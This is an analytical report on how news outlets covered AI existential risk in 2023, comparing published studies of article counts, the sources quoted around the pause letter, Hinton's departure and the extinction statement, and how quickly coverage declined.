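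In the same collection, daily totals at the ten most frequent outlets tended to rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.73. Shared events could explain this pattern, but some of the correlation may arise because newsrooms publish less at weekends.

The letter's effect on coverage is also hard to isolate because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, 15 days before the press reported the letter, and Google opened Bard to a limited number of users on 21 March. Comparing coverage after the letter with the unusually busy fortnight before it probably understates the letter's effect. Comparing it with early March probably overstates the effect, because GPT-4 would have brought some of the extra coverage anyway. Counting the articles that name GPT-4 or the letter doesn't separate the two effects, because the letter uses GPT-4 as its threshold and a journalist could hardly describe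 its demand without mentioning the model.

The Senate hearing of 16 May similarly makes it hard to measure how much coverage the extinction statement added. A two-week comparison period before the statement's release on 30 May begins on the day of the hearing. If the hearing raised the number of existential-risk stories, the comparison would understate the statement's effect. Extending the period back to early May does not help, because it would then include Hinton's interviews and a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May.

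### Dated counts from television, the web and a news database

The Tow Center's data come closest to a week-by-week record of AI coverage during the surge, although they cover ChatGPT and not existential risk. The center searched Media Cloud for online news and used the GDELT Project to measure airtime in the TV News Archive. The Columbia Journalism Review published the results as charts about six months after ChatGPT's launch, too early to include the extinction statement.

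Online coverage jumped around the beginning of February, roughly when the new Bing appeared, Google announced Bard and BuzzFeed decided to use ChatGPT to produce content. By the time the charts came out, online coverage of ChatGPT had about matched the level for cryptocurrencies in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked. Television stations began to run stories on chatbots nearly every day in early 2023. Business channels, led by CNBC, covered ChatGPT more than the cable news channels did. Among the cable news channels, CNN and Fox News covered it more than MSNBC.

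Heavy coverage on CNBC probably reflects interest in the companies and their products. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that business channels steadily ran stories about what the companies were doing with chatbots. Fox News had a different mix of stories and often mentioned Elon Musk, who had complained that ChatGPT was in danger of becoming "woke" and later called for the six-month halt. A search for "ChatGPT" would return both stories, so someone would have to watch the segments to tell whether even a sharp rise on Fox in late March was due to the letter.

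Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) covered a longer period and more articles in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*. They searched ProQuest, a commercial database, for seven terms, including "large language model", "ChatGPT", "GPT" and the names of Google's and Meta's models. After removing duplicates, articles in other languages and false matches (the search for Google's PaLM model had also found the word "palm"), they had 24,827 articles from 703 outlets, dated January 2018 to November 2023. They used software to sort the articles into 100 clusters of similar text, then labelled each cluster by hand with one of ten topics.

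Two of the topics show marked spikes. Articles about corporate technological development rose sharply in the weeks of 12 and 19 February, which the researchers connect with the announcements of Bard on 6 February and the new Bing on 7 February. Articles about regulation and security jumped in the week of 7 May, and the researchers suggest this "might be related" to the White House meeting. They are cautious about both explanations and don't mention any of the three events of the surge when discussing the spikes.

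Hinton may have contributed to the May spike. Xian and colleagues give three dates, all Sundays, but do not specify whether the Sunday opens or closes the week. If it closes the week, the February spike begins with the 6th and 7th, when Google and Microsoft made their announcements, which fits the paper's explanation better than a week starting on the 12th. The May spike would then cover 1 to 7 May, including both Hinton's departure on the Monday and the White House meeting on the Thursday. If the Sunday opens the week, the May spike still covers Hinton's interviews of 8 May. The White House meeting might explain most of the increase, but we cannot separate its effect from Hinton's using the published figures.

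The researchers' account does not mention the pause letter or the extinction statement, but this is only weak evidence that those events had little effect. The researchers gave the two spikes as examples, not as a full list. They also had no topic for existential risk, and each article could have only one topic. The regulation and security topic includes clusters on phishing, Congress and the EU's AI law, so a few hundred stories on extinction could be hard to notice within it.

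PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute company announcements, together supplied 3,076 of the articles Xian and colleagues collected, about 12 percent. Such announcements cluster around product launches. The researchers lacked full access to the database of major American newspapers, and only 128 articles, about half a percent, came from the New York Times, which broke the Hinton story. Their data are good evidence that generative-AI news responded to company launches in February, but they probably undercount the kind of newspaper coverage in which warnings about extinction appeared.

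Coverage may also have peaked at different times in different countries. Regulation and security made up 31 percent of articles from the UK and 35 percent of those from Canada, while the largest topic in the US was business, at 21 percent. AI coverage could have peaked in May in the UK and in February in the US, even if outlets in both countries reported the same events.

### Front pages and homepages

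On the evening of the extinction statement, CNN's media newsletter, Reliable Sources, complained that most newsrooms had treated the warning as "just another headline". It said some major news organisations had not put an article about it on their homepages. It compared this with the early days of the Covid-19 pandemic, when newsrooms reported on a virus spreading abroad but did not yet treat it as an emergency. Goudarzi wrote that day that industry professionals had issued "yet another warning", which also suggests that the story had become familiar.

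CNN's claim about homepages was an impression. CNN did not list the homepages, say when it had looked at them or compare the statement with any other story. It also published the newsletter on the day of release, before the next morning's newspapers. The Center for AI Safety reports that the statement appeared on the front page of the New York Times. Both accounts can be true, because CNN referred to "some" organisations and to websites, where editors replace the top stories several times a day.

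Other critics thought the coverage was excessive. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of the year's "AI panic", describes a "headline competition" that began in February with a New York Times story about Microsoft's chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer called that story one of the most-read in the paper's history. Techdirt considered Time magazine's 12 June cover, "The End of Humanity", the height of the competition. Magazines are often dated later than the day they go on sale, so readers may have seen the cover closer to the statement than its date suggests.

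CNN and Techdirt mostly disagree about how much coverage the claim deserved. One day on the front page was far too little if the signatories were right, and a magazine cover was far too much if the danger was remote or imaginary. Neither side measures how prominent the stories actually were. A researcher could do this with archived homepages, by checking 50 news sites at fixed hours on 30 and 31 May, recording whether the statement appeared and how far down the page, and doing the same for the pause letter on 29 and 30 March. No one seems to have done this.

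CNN's complaint is compatible with a high article count, because republished news agency reports can add many articles to a database without any editor choosing to feature the story. Even if many articles appeared on 30 May, most readers may not have noticed any of them.

### Which event was the peak

The published series put the busiest point in different places, depending on what the researchers counted.

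| Source | What the researchers counted | Busiest point in spring 2023 | Covers June 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Tow Center data | Online articles on ChatGPT | Early February, with a later spike around a hearing in Congress | No |
| *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* | Headlines on ChatGPT and AI | Still rising in March | No |
| Roe and Perkins | British headlines on AI | May | No, ends 30 May |
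| Xian and colleagues | Articles on corporate development of generative AI | Weeks of 12 and 19 February | Yes |
| Xian and colleagues | Articles on regulation and security | Week of 7 May | Yes |

None of these series counts existential-risk stories. Three of them also end before the extinction statement could have had much effect, so they could not show a peak in June.

The choice of search terms would probably determine when coverage appears to peak. A search for "pause" or "moratorium" would favour late March and April, because those words come from the letter's demand. A search for "existential" would pick up much of the coverage of Hinton in early May, but not the text of the extinction statement, while a search for "extinction" would favour the days after 30 May. A search for "AI risk" might show no clear peak, since the vague references to danger that Ryazanov and colleagues found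 can appear in almost any kind of AI story.

Monthly totals would introduce another bias. The press first reported the pause letter with three days of March left, and the extinction statement came out with two days of May left, so most coverage of each came the following month. Hinton's departure, the White House meeting and the Senate hearing also fell in May. A monthly chart could easily show May as the peak, even if the busiest week began with the extinction statement.

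Stories mainly about extinction most likely peaked in the week after 30 May. Coverage of the statement focused on extinction, while coverage of the letter was spread across jobs, misinformation and the fate of civilisation, and the first reports on Hinton did not mention extinction. The British adviser's remarks and Rees's reply added more coverage in the following days. Nerlich, who was reading the British press at the time, wrote that AI as an existential risk had become "a major talking point" by the end of May and that the statement had caused a stir.

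This judgement rests on the wording and timing of stories, and a proper count could overturn it. The strongest alternative is probably the week of 29 March, when Yudkowsky's article, the letter and the White House exchange came within a few days of each other. The evidence doesn't show when stories that only mention extinction peaked. Writers kept using the letter, Hinton and the statement as background, so the number of passing mentions could have kept growing after the events themselves were no longer front-page news.

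## Who was quoted before and during the surge

By June 2023 British newspapers were quoting warnings about human extinction from a wider range of people. For a decade the usual sources had been a philosopher, an astronomer and a physicist, joined from 2015 by Elon Musk. In spring 2023 some of the people who had built the technology began to give the same warning. The change is clear from reading the articles, but its size is harder to establish, because the researchers who counted sources used articles from before ChatGPT, and those who studied spring 2023 either read a few articles closely or counted something else.

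### Three ways to count sources

A source is a person or organisation that a story quotes or paraphrases. A researcher can count the articles that cite a group of sources, the quotations the group receives, or the different people in it. In a hypothetical example, ten articles about AI cite two company executives, six university researchers and one campaigner.

| Group | Articles that cite it | Quotations | Different people |
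|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| University researchers | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Campaigner | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Executives are quoted in the most articles, because reporters added a line from one of them to most stories. The campaigner is quoted most often, because three reporters interviewed her at length. University researchers are the largest group of people quoted, because reporters kept calling different ones. People could cite these ten articles to argue either that the press listens too much to executives or that it listens too much to campaigners.

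The choice of what to count matters for the surge because a few people gave many interviews. A count of people would include Hinton only once, however often newspapers quoted him, so it would barely reflect his interviews in early May. A count of articles would show how widely reporters cited him, but a two-page interview would count the same as a background sentence in a story about Nvidia. A count of quotations would separate those two, but coders would have to agree on where one quotation ends and the next begins.

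### The usual sources before ChatGPT

The roughly 200 British newspaper articles that Nerlich collected mention a fairly small circle of people. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the academic study of existential risk, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both appear in the earliest of them, from 2007. Bostrom continues to appear in her sample, but Kurzweil does not. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Nerlich writes that Rees and the centre dominated the discussion for some time. Stephen Hawking joined in 2014 with an article in the Independent that he wrote with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Musk appears frequently from 2015.

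Most of these people, including Rees and Hawking, had made their names outside AI research, though Russell had co-written a textbook on AI and Kurzweil was a computer scientist. Musk had a stake in the industry. OpenAI first appears in Nerlich's sample in a December 2015 Financial Times article about the $1 billion project that Musk and others had just announced.

Her survey describes which sources recur but does not count how often they appear, and her search terms probably favoured some of them. She searched for "existential risk", a phrase in the Cambridge centre's name, so her results would include an article that mentioned AI and quoted one of the centre's staff, even if the quotation was about pandemics. The regular sources did not always express alarm about AI. In September 2022 Rees told the Sunday Telegraph, "We're more likely to suffer from human stupidity than artificial intelligence."

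Before the pause letter, other open letters had given the press long lists of worried experts. Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed one against autonomous weapons in 2015, and Musk and 115 other specialists called for a ban on such weapons in 2017. The pause letter was the same kind of news story, but its demand was more radical.

General AI news relied on a different set of people. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of the British media that Scott Brennen led at the Reuters Institute in Oxford. Nearly 60 percent of the articles in that study concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33 percent of the distinct sources, almost twice as many as universities did. Ryazanov and colleagues cite another study by Brennen's team, covering 30 years of American and British news, in which the ten most-cited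 AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space and women made up only 6 percent of the experts.

The most detailed count of sources covers the year before ChatGPT. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles with AI as their central topic, published between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022. Of these, 100 came from the Wall Street Journal, 60 from the New York Times and 48 from the Washington Post. Three graduate students recorded which kinds of source each article cited and whether it gave more weight to the benefits of AI or to its costs, which included risks and technical failings.

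| Kind of source | Articles that cite at least one | Share of the 208 | Of these, articles that mostly stress costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, current staff | 155 | 75% | 30% |
| Experts outside companies | 134 | 64% | 34% |
| Government and politicians | 35 | 17% | 63% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 15% | 56% |
| Activists | 8 | 4% | 88% |

An article that cites an executive, a professor and a senator appears in three rows, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. An article with five executives and one professor adds one to each group's row in this table, but in a count of people it would add five to one group and one to the other. This helps explain why business is only slightly ahead of outside experts here, while industry had nearly twice as many sources as universities in Brennen's study. The two studies also differ in country and year, and "experts outside companies"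 is a broader category than academics, so the difference between their results is not evidence that industry's influence declined after 2018.

Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. In 167 of the 208 articles, at least one did. Of the articles that cited only such people, 71 percent mostly stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of those that cited none. University researchers discussing systems they were building counted as having a stake, and they too were noticeably more positive.

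Only a few of the study's 208 articles raised the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and appeared mostly when someone was criticising them. The three American papers therefore had hardly any established sources on extinction in the year before ChatGPT, while the British press had been quoting Bostrom and Rees for a decade. The study covers one year and three elite newspapers, and it records kinds of source, not names.

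French newspapers were similar to the British and American ones in their general AI coverage. Between 2016 and 2019, the names that most often appeared together in nine national papers' articles on AI were those of large technology companies, French and European politicians, carmakers and defence firms. Trade unionists and the Communist Party formed a small separate cluster. These names were mentioned, not necessarily quoted, so Google, for example, could appear often because others were complaining about it.

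### More statements and more leaders

Ryazanov and colleagues interpret their data as showing that journalists writing about AI reported more of what people said after ChatGPT appeared. They analysed sentences on AI from 18 free news sites, using semantic frames, which are labels for types of situation. The frame "Statement" covers wording in which a speaker tells somebody something. It was the most common, with 14,246 occurrences, or about one in 30 frames. "Leadership" covers titles and positions of power, such as "CEO", and verbs for leading. Both frames took a larger share of the total in the six months after 30 November 2022 than in the six months before, and both were among the four common frames whose share changed most.

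The researchers read 50 examples of each to find out why. They concluded that journalists were quoting experts and press releases more often, and that executives, national leaders and lawmakers had become more prominent in AI news. In their abstract, they make the slightly stronger claim that the discussion had become "increasingly centred around experts and political leaders".

Neither frame measures who was quoted, though, as the researchers' own examples show. Their example of "Statement" is a sentence in which the New York Times reported that Google's chief executive had issued a "code red" over ChatGPT, and the program identified the newspaper as the speaker. Their example of "Leadership" describes Sam Altman as the tech titan of the AI age but doesn't report anything he said.

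Ryazanov and colleagues note that AI, and especially ChatGPT, was the speaker much more often in the second half of the year, when journalists printed chatbots' answers and wrote that the chatbots "said" or "claimed" things. Some of the growth in "Statement" therefore came from quoting chatbots, though it is unclear how much. The researchers found 1,011 sentences after the launch in which "AI" had a human role such as speaking or believing, far fewer than the 14,246 statements, but that search did not cover sentences that name ChatGPT as the speaker.

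The "Warning" frame shows more about who was speaking. In 18 percent of cases, the description of the person or group giving the warning included the word "AI", as in "AI experts". Reporters often presented those who warned as people from the field. The figure doesn't distinguish a professor of AI from the head of an AI company.

The data would allow a stricter test, because the labelling program identifies the speaker of a warning wherever the sentence names one. It found only 845 warnings after the launch, so someone could read them all in a few days and list the speakers by name, employer and month. The researchers did not publish such a list, and their collection ends too early to include most reports on the extinction statement.

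### Builders of the technology as sources

Nerlich titles the 2023 part of her survey "insiders warn". She describes Hinton as a new player and OpenAI, Altman and ChatGPT itself as the major ones. The Center for AI Safety appears in her account only at the very end of May, in a Guardian report on its statement. Her evidence that the center was a regular source is much weaker, since she took her summary of its views from a BBC report outside her sample.

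Insiders seem to have joined the people quoted before the surge rather than replaced them, though no one has counted the names. Musk signed the pause letter, and the Independent was still quoting Rees in June. By then politicians had joined them too. The latest headline in her sample, from the Times, is about the United States joining a summit on AI risk that Rishi Sunak was planning.

The closest study of British sources during these months is *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation from the London School of Economics. Horváthová searched a newspaper database for articles on AI as an existential risk from 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023, and kept 196 relevant articles, from 33 newspapers, out of 423 results. The weekly number of articles rose over the six months and peaked in May, but her search ended on the day the extinction statement came out, so it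 could not have found a later peak. Her definition was also broader than existential risk alone, because it included discussions of autonomous weapons. Most of the articles mentioned the risk only in passing.

She then chose five of the 196 to analyse in detail and based her conclusions about sources on them. A Daily Mail article of 29 March about the pause letter cited Musk, Steve Wozniak, Altman and Bill Gates, and also mentioned Donald Trump and Jeremy Corbyn. The Independent's report on the extinction statement quoted Altman, Hinton, Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. The Herald, a Scottish paper, reported Altman's call for regulation and then discussed what AI might do for Scottish industry. The other two were by sceptics. In the Guardian, the novelist Stephen Marche called talk of an AI apocalypse silly, and in the Times, the Oxford professors John Tasioulas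 and Nigel Shadbolt argued that humans were still in control.

Nerlich's sample also includes Shadbolt, who told the Guardian in 2015 that quite simple programs could become an existential risk if people used them on a large enough scale. Nerlich called his a "lone voice" among more alarmed ones. Newspapers had thus been quoting the same doubters repeatedly, as well as the same people who warned of the risk.

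Horváthová found that Altman, Musk and Hinton dominated the five articles. All the sources were men from richer Western countries, and one of the few women mentioned appeared because someone had misused her picture. Reporters presented academics and company heads as a single group of "experts", and only Marche really questioned their motives.

Five articles can show how journalists handled these warnings, but not how often they handled them that way. She picked the five to cover the range of themes in the sample, rather than at random, and stopped when further articles added nothing new. She also writes that she opposes the focus on distant outcomes and that her left-wing politics influence her reading. She may still be right about the five articles, but "dominate" is her judgement from reading them, not a count across all 196. Musk was already prominent in earlier coverage, and she notes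 that 12 percent of the articles in Brennen's 2018 study referred to him.

A study of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo covers June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the whole surge. According to *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester press release about the study, João Magalhães and Rik Smit found governments, companies, experts and citizens competing over AI in all three newspapers. Journalists at each paper commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and tended to treat it as inevitable even when they were unsure where it would lead. Magalhães thinks journalists should have given more space to people who call for "radical resistance" to how companies develop and introduce AI. The press release doesn't include the number of articles or a count of sources, so the study is best treated as qualitative. Its findings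 make it less likely that comparisons with nuclear war were peculiar to the English-speaking press.

### The dispute over whose voices were heard

Some AI ethics researchers objected to this coverage while it was happening, and their complaint predated the surge. In June 2022 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both worked on AI ethics at Google, published a Washington Post article, quoted by Vicsek and colleagues, that urged the media to focus on "holding power to account" instead of falling for seemingly magical systems that companies had hyped. Horváthová describes a wider community of researchers and activists who regard the debate about existential risk as a distraction from discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. These critics objected that speculative harms displaced present ones and that people from industry did most of the talking.

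The counts give little support to the claim about subjects, at least for AI news as a whole. Ryazanov and colleagues found that specific harms such as fraud accounted for much of the growth in talk of danger, and existential risk was a small part of the harms that Allaham and colleagues counted. Horváthová found that even writers who raised extinction usually gave it a short passage, often a quotation from somebody influential, before moving on to jobs, disinformation or the arms race with China.

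None of these counts measures prominence, and a short passage at the top of a story can matter more than a long one at the bottom. Displacement could also have happened in a few very visible places, such as front pages, without changing the totals. Settling that would require a record of which stories editors chose not to run or ran further down, and newsrooms don't publish such records.

The claim about people has better support, but most of it predates the surge. Business sources appeared in three quarters of the articles from elite American outlets in 2021 and 2022, while activists appeared in 8 of the 208. Women and critics of the industry were scarce in AI news long before the extinction statement. A comparable figure for spring 2023 is missing, so it is unclear whether industry's lead grew.

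Industry's share of the coverage may not have grown, because it was already so large, but the message from industry sources did change. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, articles that relied on people with a stake in a product were usually favourable to AI. A year later, people with far larger stakes were warning that AI might end humanity. Marche argued in the Guardian that such warnings are a form of advertising, since a product powerful enough to destroy the world must also be worth investing in. Horváthová raises the possibility of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. She quotes an October 2023 letter to the Financial Times that compares AI companies to someone who shouts "fire" in an empty theatre and then turns up with the fire engine.

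Both explanations are plausible for an executive who wants investors or friendly regulation. They fit Hinton poorly, since he had just left his job at Google to speak freely. They also concern motive, and a warning that helps the speaker's company can still be correct. Reporters should mention a company's interest in a claim alongside the claim, which Horváthová says most of the articles she read did not do.

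Hinton, like Gebru, was a former Google employee. Articles that cited former employees mostly stressed the downsides of AI, and several of those from 2021 and 2022 were about Gebru, whom Google had fired. Reporters seem to value critics who have seen a company from the inside. If so, leaving Google made Hinton a more attractive source than he had been as an employee or would have been as a professor who had never worked there. The same preference would work against activists, who have no employer to leave.

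Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that reporters quoted the warnings but rarely mentioned the movements and money behind them. The movements are effective altruism, whose members try to do the most good they can with their donations and careers, and rationality, an online community centred on improving reasoning, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky is a leading figure. She writes that the biggest funders were the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, along with Sam Bankman-Fried, a former billionaire whom she describes as a felon. She also thinks that reporters who cover the Future of Life Institute's lobbying should mention that the institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021.

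She offers interviews with technology journalists but no count of articles. Horváthová's dissertation provides some support, because all five articles she studied included people or institutions she linked to effective altruism, though none named the movement. Those links need checking, however, because she wrongly credits Bostrom with founding the Future of Life Institute, and a loose enough definition would connect almost anyone in the field to the movement. Searching all 196 articles for the names of the movements and the three donors would be a better test and would take an afternoon.

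Even if Weiss-Blatt is right about the omission, its importance is arguable. A donor who funds research on extinction because he fears it has a different interest from an executive who sells AI. The donor's money might lead to more warnings than the evidence justifies, but he does not profit if readers believe them. Weiss-Blatt answers that readers can judge this only if they know about the funding. She suggests that reporters ask who is warning, what ideas influenced them and who pays for their work. These questions seem reasonable, and they would apply equally to critics of the extinction claim and to the companies.

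Nielsen disagrees in part with the view that the press panicked. He accepts that some outlets ran stories about killer robots, but the research he reviews found that AI coverage was generally positive and led by industry. Most of that research predates the chatbot boom. The two accounts may describe different articles, with cheerful ones following product launches and grim ones following extinction warnings. Commercial incentives would encourage both. According to Weiss-Blatt, a Guardian journalist wrote that the paper's piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its piece on best cases.

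Many of those who signed the extinction statement were academics with no product to sell, which is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the statement as marketing. It is a weaker defence of the coverage, because the reports named only a handful of the signatories. The Guardian's report, which Nerlich quotes, referred to "hundreds of executives and academics" and then mentioned the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Of the four people quoted in the Independent's report, three worked for AI companies and the fourth was Hinton, who had announced his departure from Google that month.

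Academics can also have a stake in AI even if they have no product to sell. The university researchers in Vicsek and colleagues' sample who promoted their own systems were hoping for funding or recognition. But that interest made them more enthusiastic about AI, and it should discourage computer scientists from telling the public that their field might kill everyone. Researchers who specialise in AI risk have a different incentive, because alarm brings attention and grants to their work.

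A researcher could at least settle who got the space by taking every report on the extinction statement from 30 May to 2 June and recording each person cited, their employer and the number of words they received. If executives supplied most of the words, the critics would be right about the coverage, even though many of the statement's signatories were academics. In Sweden, academics wrote most of the opinion pieces on AI, and those pieces contained little discussion of extinction.

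## How quickly coverage fell and where it settled

Existential-risk stories most likely peaked in the week after 30 May 2023. The speed of the fall from that peak can be given as a half-life, the time in which excess coverage, the number of stories above the baseline, drops by half. If the same fraction of the excess disappears every week, then

excess coverage after t weeks = initial excess × 2^(−t/h)

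where h is the half-life in weeks.

In an invented example, a group of newspapers publishes 40 existential-risk stories in an ordinary week, 600 in the peak week and 180 four weeks later. Excess coverage, the number of stories above the ordinary 40, falls from 560 to 140. It has halved twice in four weeks, so its half-life is two weeks.

### Overlapping declines

The formula describes coverage of a single event, but the surge had three events in nine weeks. Newspapers reported Hinton's departure 33 days after the pause letter, and the extinction statement came out 29 days after that. The half-life determines how much of the letter's coverage was still running on those dates.

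| Half-life | Letter's excess left on 1 May | Letter's excess left on 30 May |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4% | 0.2% |
| 2 weeks | 20% | 5% |
| 4 weeks | 44% | 22% |

With a two-week half-life, about a fifth of the letter's excess coverage would remain when the news about Hinton broke. In the invented example, that is nearly 110 stories a week that a researcher could easily credit to the Hinton news by mistake. With a one-week half-life, the events would be almost separate, and a researcher could measure the decline after each. With a four-week half-life, coverage of the events would overlap and form one long rise. The surge therefore can't be read as one decline from a single peak.

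This is slightly circular, because the half-life is needed to separate the events but can only be measured once they are separated. A researcher with weekly counts could get around this by fitting all three events at once, treating each week's excess as the sum of what remains from each. The simplest version assumes that coverage of every event fades at the same rate, which is doubtful because Hinton kept giving interviews for at least a week, while the extinction statement was a single sentence released on one day. The weeks after the statement are easier to analyze because it was the last of the three events, although the British adviser's remarks added new stories in early June.

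### Returning to the baseline or settling above it

The half-life also depends on the baseline. If the newspapers in the example normally published 100 existential-risk stories a week, the excess fell from 500 to 80, and the half-life is about a week and a half. Using a baseline from February 2023 instead of autumn 2022 could make a similar difference, even with the same counts from the surge.

Newspaper coverage might also have settled at a new level, such as 150 stories a week, instead of returning to 40. Measured against 150, the excess fell from 450 to 30 in four weeks, a half-life of about one week. A slow return to 40 and a fast fall to 150 give identical figures for the peak week and the week four weeks later. Eight weeks after the peak, however, the weekly count would be 75 stories with the slow return and 152 with the fast fall.

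A researcher who stopped counting after a month could not tell whether the surge was a long episode that ended or a short one that permanently increased how often newspapers mention existential risk from AI. Answering that requires counts that run well past June 2023.

### What people expected in 2023

Some people who wanted the public to worry about extinction expected the attention to disappear quickly. Shortly after the pause letter, one advocate urged others in the field to accept any interview they could get, and to return to the same programmes if necessary, arguing that even the biggest news stories last a median of seven days. The advocate treated accuracy as secondary, because people new to the subject would remember little beyond the claim that AI might kill everyone and could look up the details if they wanted them. Others objected that the message "AI is powerful" spreads more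 easily than "AI is dangerous", and that earlier warnings had helped inspire the founding of the companies now building AI.

A researcher in the same field worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. If AI capable of causing extinction was more than ten years away, by about 2028 the public would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would look silly, and politicians who had backed it would be embarrassed, just as the real danger was approaching. Some readers thought this unlikely because AI would keep visibly improving, so few people would conclude that the warnings had been a false alarm.

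Weekly counts could test the first prediction, which is about volume. A median life of seven days is different from a half-life of one week, but it points towards the top row of the table above. Story counts could not test the second prediction, because an article in 2028 mocking the people who predicted extinction would repeat their claim and so count as an existential-risk story. Testing it would mean recording whether each article treats the claim as serious, and comparing comparable sets of articles over several years.

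### Dutch news about ChatGPT

The best measurement of a decline during 2023 is of news coverage of ChatGPT. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) collected 2,056 Dutch articles that mentioned ChatGPT and were published between 1 January and 31 October 2023. The articles came from 17 outlets, counting a newspaper's print and online editions separately. The researchers were testing the theory of moral panics, which are periods of intense and mostly negative public attention to a supposed threat. From this theory, they predicted that newspapers would pay increasing attention to ChatGPT and describe it more and more negatively.

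Attention rose, then gradually fell. Over the ten months, the trend was a slight decline of about 0.05 standard deviations a month, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Critical sentences about ChatGPT became less common and neutral ones more common, but the overall balance between positive and negative hardly changed. The researchers concluded that there was no sign of a moral panic.

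The half-life of the coverage can't be worked out from the published trend. The researchers standardised each outlet's monthly total, measuring how far it was above or below that outlet's own average in units of its usual variation. This is a sensible way to keep large newspapers from dominating the trend, but a drop of half a standard deviation could be three articles at one outlet and thirty at another, and the method gives no baseline. Their measure of sentiment also covers only sentences that mention ChatGPT, so an article that described the chatbot neutrally and then quoted a warning that future AI might wipe out humanity would score as neutral.

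The end date matters more than any of this. The researchers left out November and December to match the dates of their survey. They had 2,613 articles for the whole of 2023 after removing duplicates, so 557 of them must date from those two months. Dutch coverage of ChatGPT therefore seems to have averaged about 280 articles a month at the end of the year, about a third more than the January to October average of 206. The small net decline might well have disappeared if the study had run to December.

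### The November summit

On 1 November 2023, the day after the Dutch study ends, the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who was back in charge within days. His dismissal is a more likely source of the extra Dutch articles than the summit, because almost any article about it would mention ChatGPT, while a report on the summit could easily leave it out. The chatbot's first anniversary, on 30 November, may also have contributed.

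Other collections don't show whether the summit revived existential-risk coverage either. Bruinsma and colleagues stopped gathering Swedish opinion pieces on 25 October, a week before the summit. Xian and colleagues continued into November but did not include existential risk among their topics.

A rebound would affect the estimated half-life as well as the total. If coverage fell quickly in June and July, kept falling, and then jumped in November, a single curve fitted to the whole half-year would show a slow decline. The safer approach is to fit only the weeks from the peak to the end of October and treat the November summit as a new event with its own excess coverage.

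### Falling volume and falling share

If AI news kept growing after June 2023, as the Dutch totals for the end of the year suggest, existential-risk stories could also have become a smaller share of AI news without becoming any rarer.

Suppose that the share halves every s months while the number of AI stories doubles every d months. Volume, the product of the two, then halves every H months, where

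1/H = 1/s − 1/d

With invented figures, if existential risk's share of AI news halves every six months while total AI news doubles every twelve, the number of existential-risk stories halves every twelve months (1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12). If AI news also doubles every six months, the number does not fall. For simplicity, this counts all existential-risk stories, not only those above the baseline.

In that last case, someone who reads only articles about AI would find the subject in half as large a share of them after six months, while someone who reads a general newspaper would come across it as often as before. One critic could therefore say that the alarm has died down and another that the press is still full of it, and both could be describing the same newspapers accurately.

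### Existential risk as a share of reported harms

Only Allaham and colleagues give figures for share that extend beyond 2023. They found that, overall, 7.24 percent of articles mentioning some harm from AI mentioned existential risk. The share was 6.7 percent in North America and 9.0 percent in Europe. It was about as high in the Middle East as in Europe, and lowest in Africa.

The regional figures, like the overall one, pool articles from January 2022 to October 2024, so they do not describe the surge or its aftermath separately. Eleven of those 34 months came before ChatGPT's release and 16 came after June 2023. Outlets published far less about AI in 2022, so articles from after the surge probably make up a large part of the sample, but the published percentages do not show how large.

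The overall figure of 7.24 percent does not show whether the share of these articles mentioning existential risk rose during the surge. The share could have been about 7 percent throughout. Alternatively, to use invented numbers, if a fifth of the articles dated from the surge, the share could have been 15 percent during the surge and about 5 percent at other times.

The gap between the regions is also hard to interpret. The collection contains only articles in English that were free to read, so "Europe" probably consists largely of Britain, where the government was organising the summit. Coverage also varied with outlets' politics. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles on AI harms and left-leaning ones in 6.8 percent, a gap about as wide as the one between Europe and North America. In Oceania the right-leaning figure was 23.1 percent, but the sample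 has very few right-leaning outlets there, so a few articles could account for it.

Missing web pages would make a timeline based on this collection unreliable. The researchers found addresses for 163,314 suitable articles but could retrieve the text of only 42,853, because the others were behind paywalls or no longer online. Older pages are more likely to have disappeared, so a monthly count of the surviving articles would understate coverage in 2022 and early 2023 and make any later decline look smaller. The share of AI articles that are about extinction would be less affected, unless those articles disappear at a different rate from other articles about AI.

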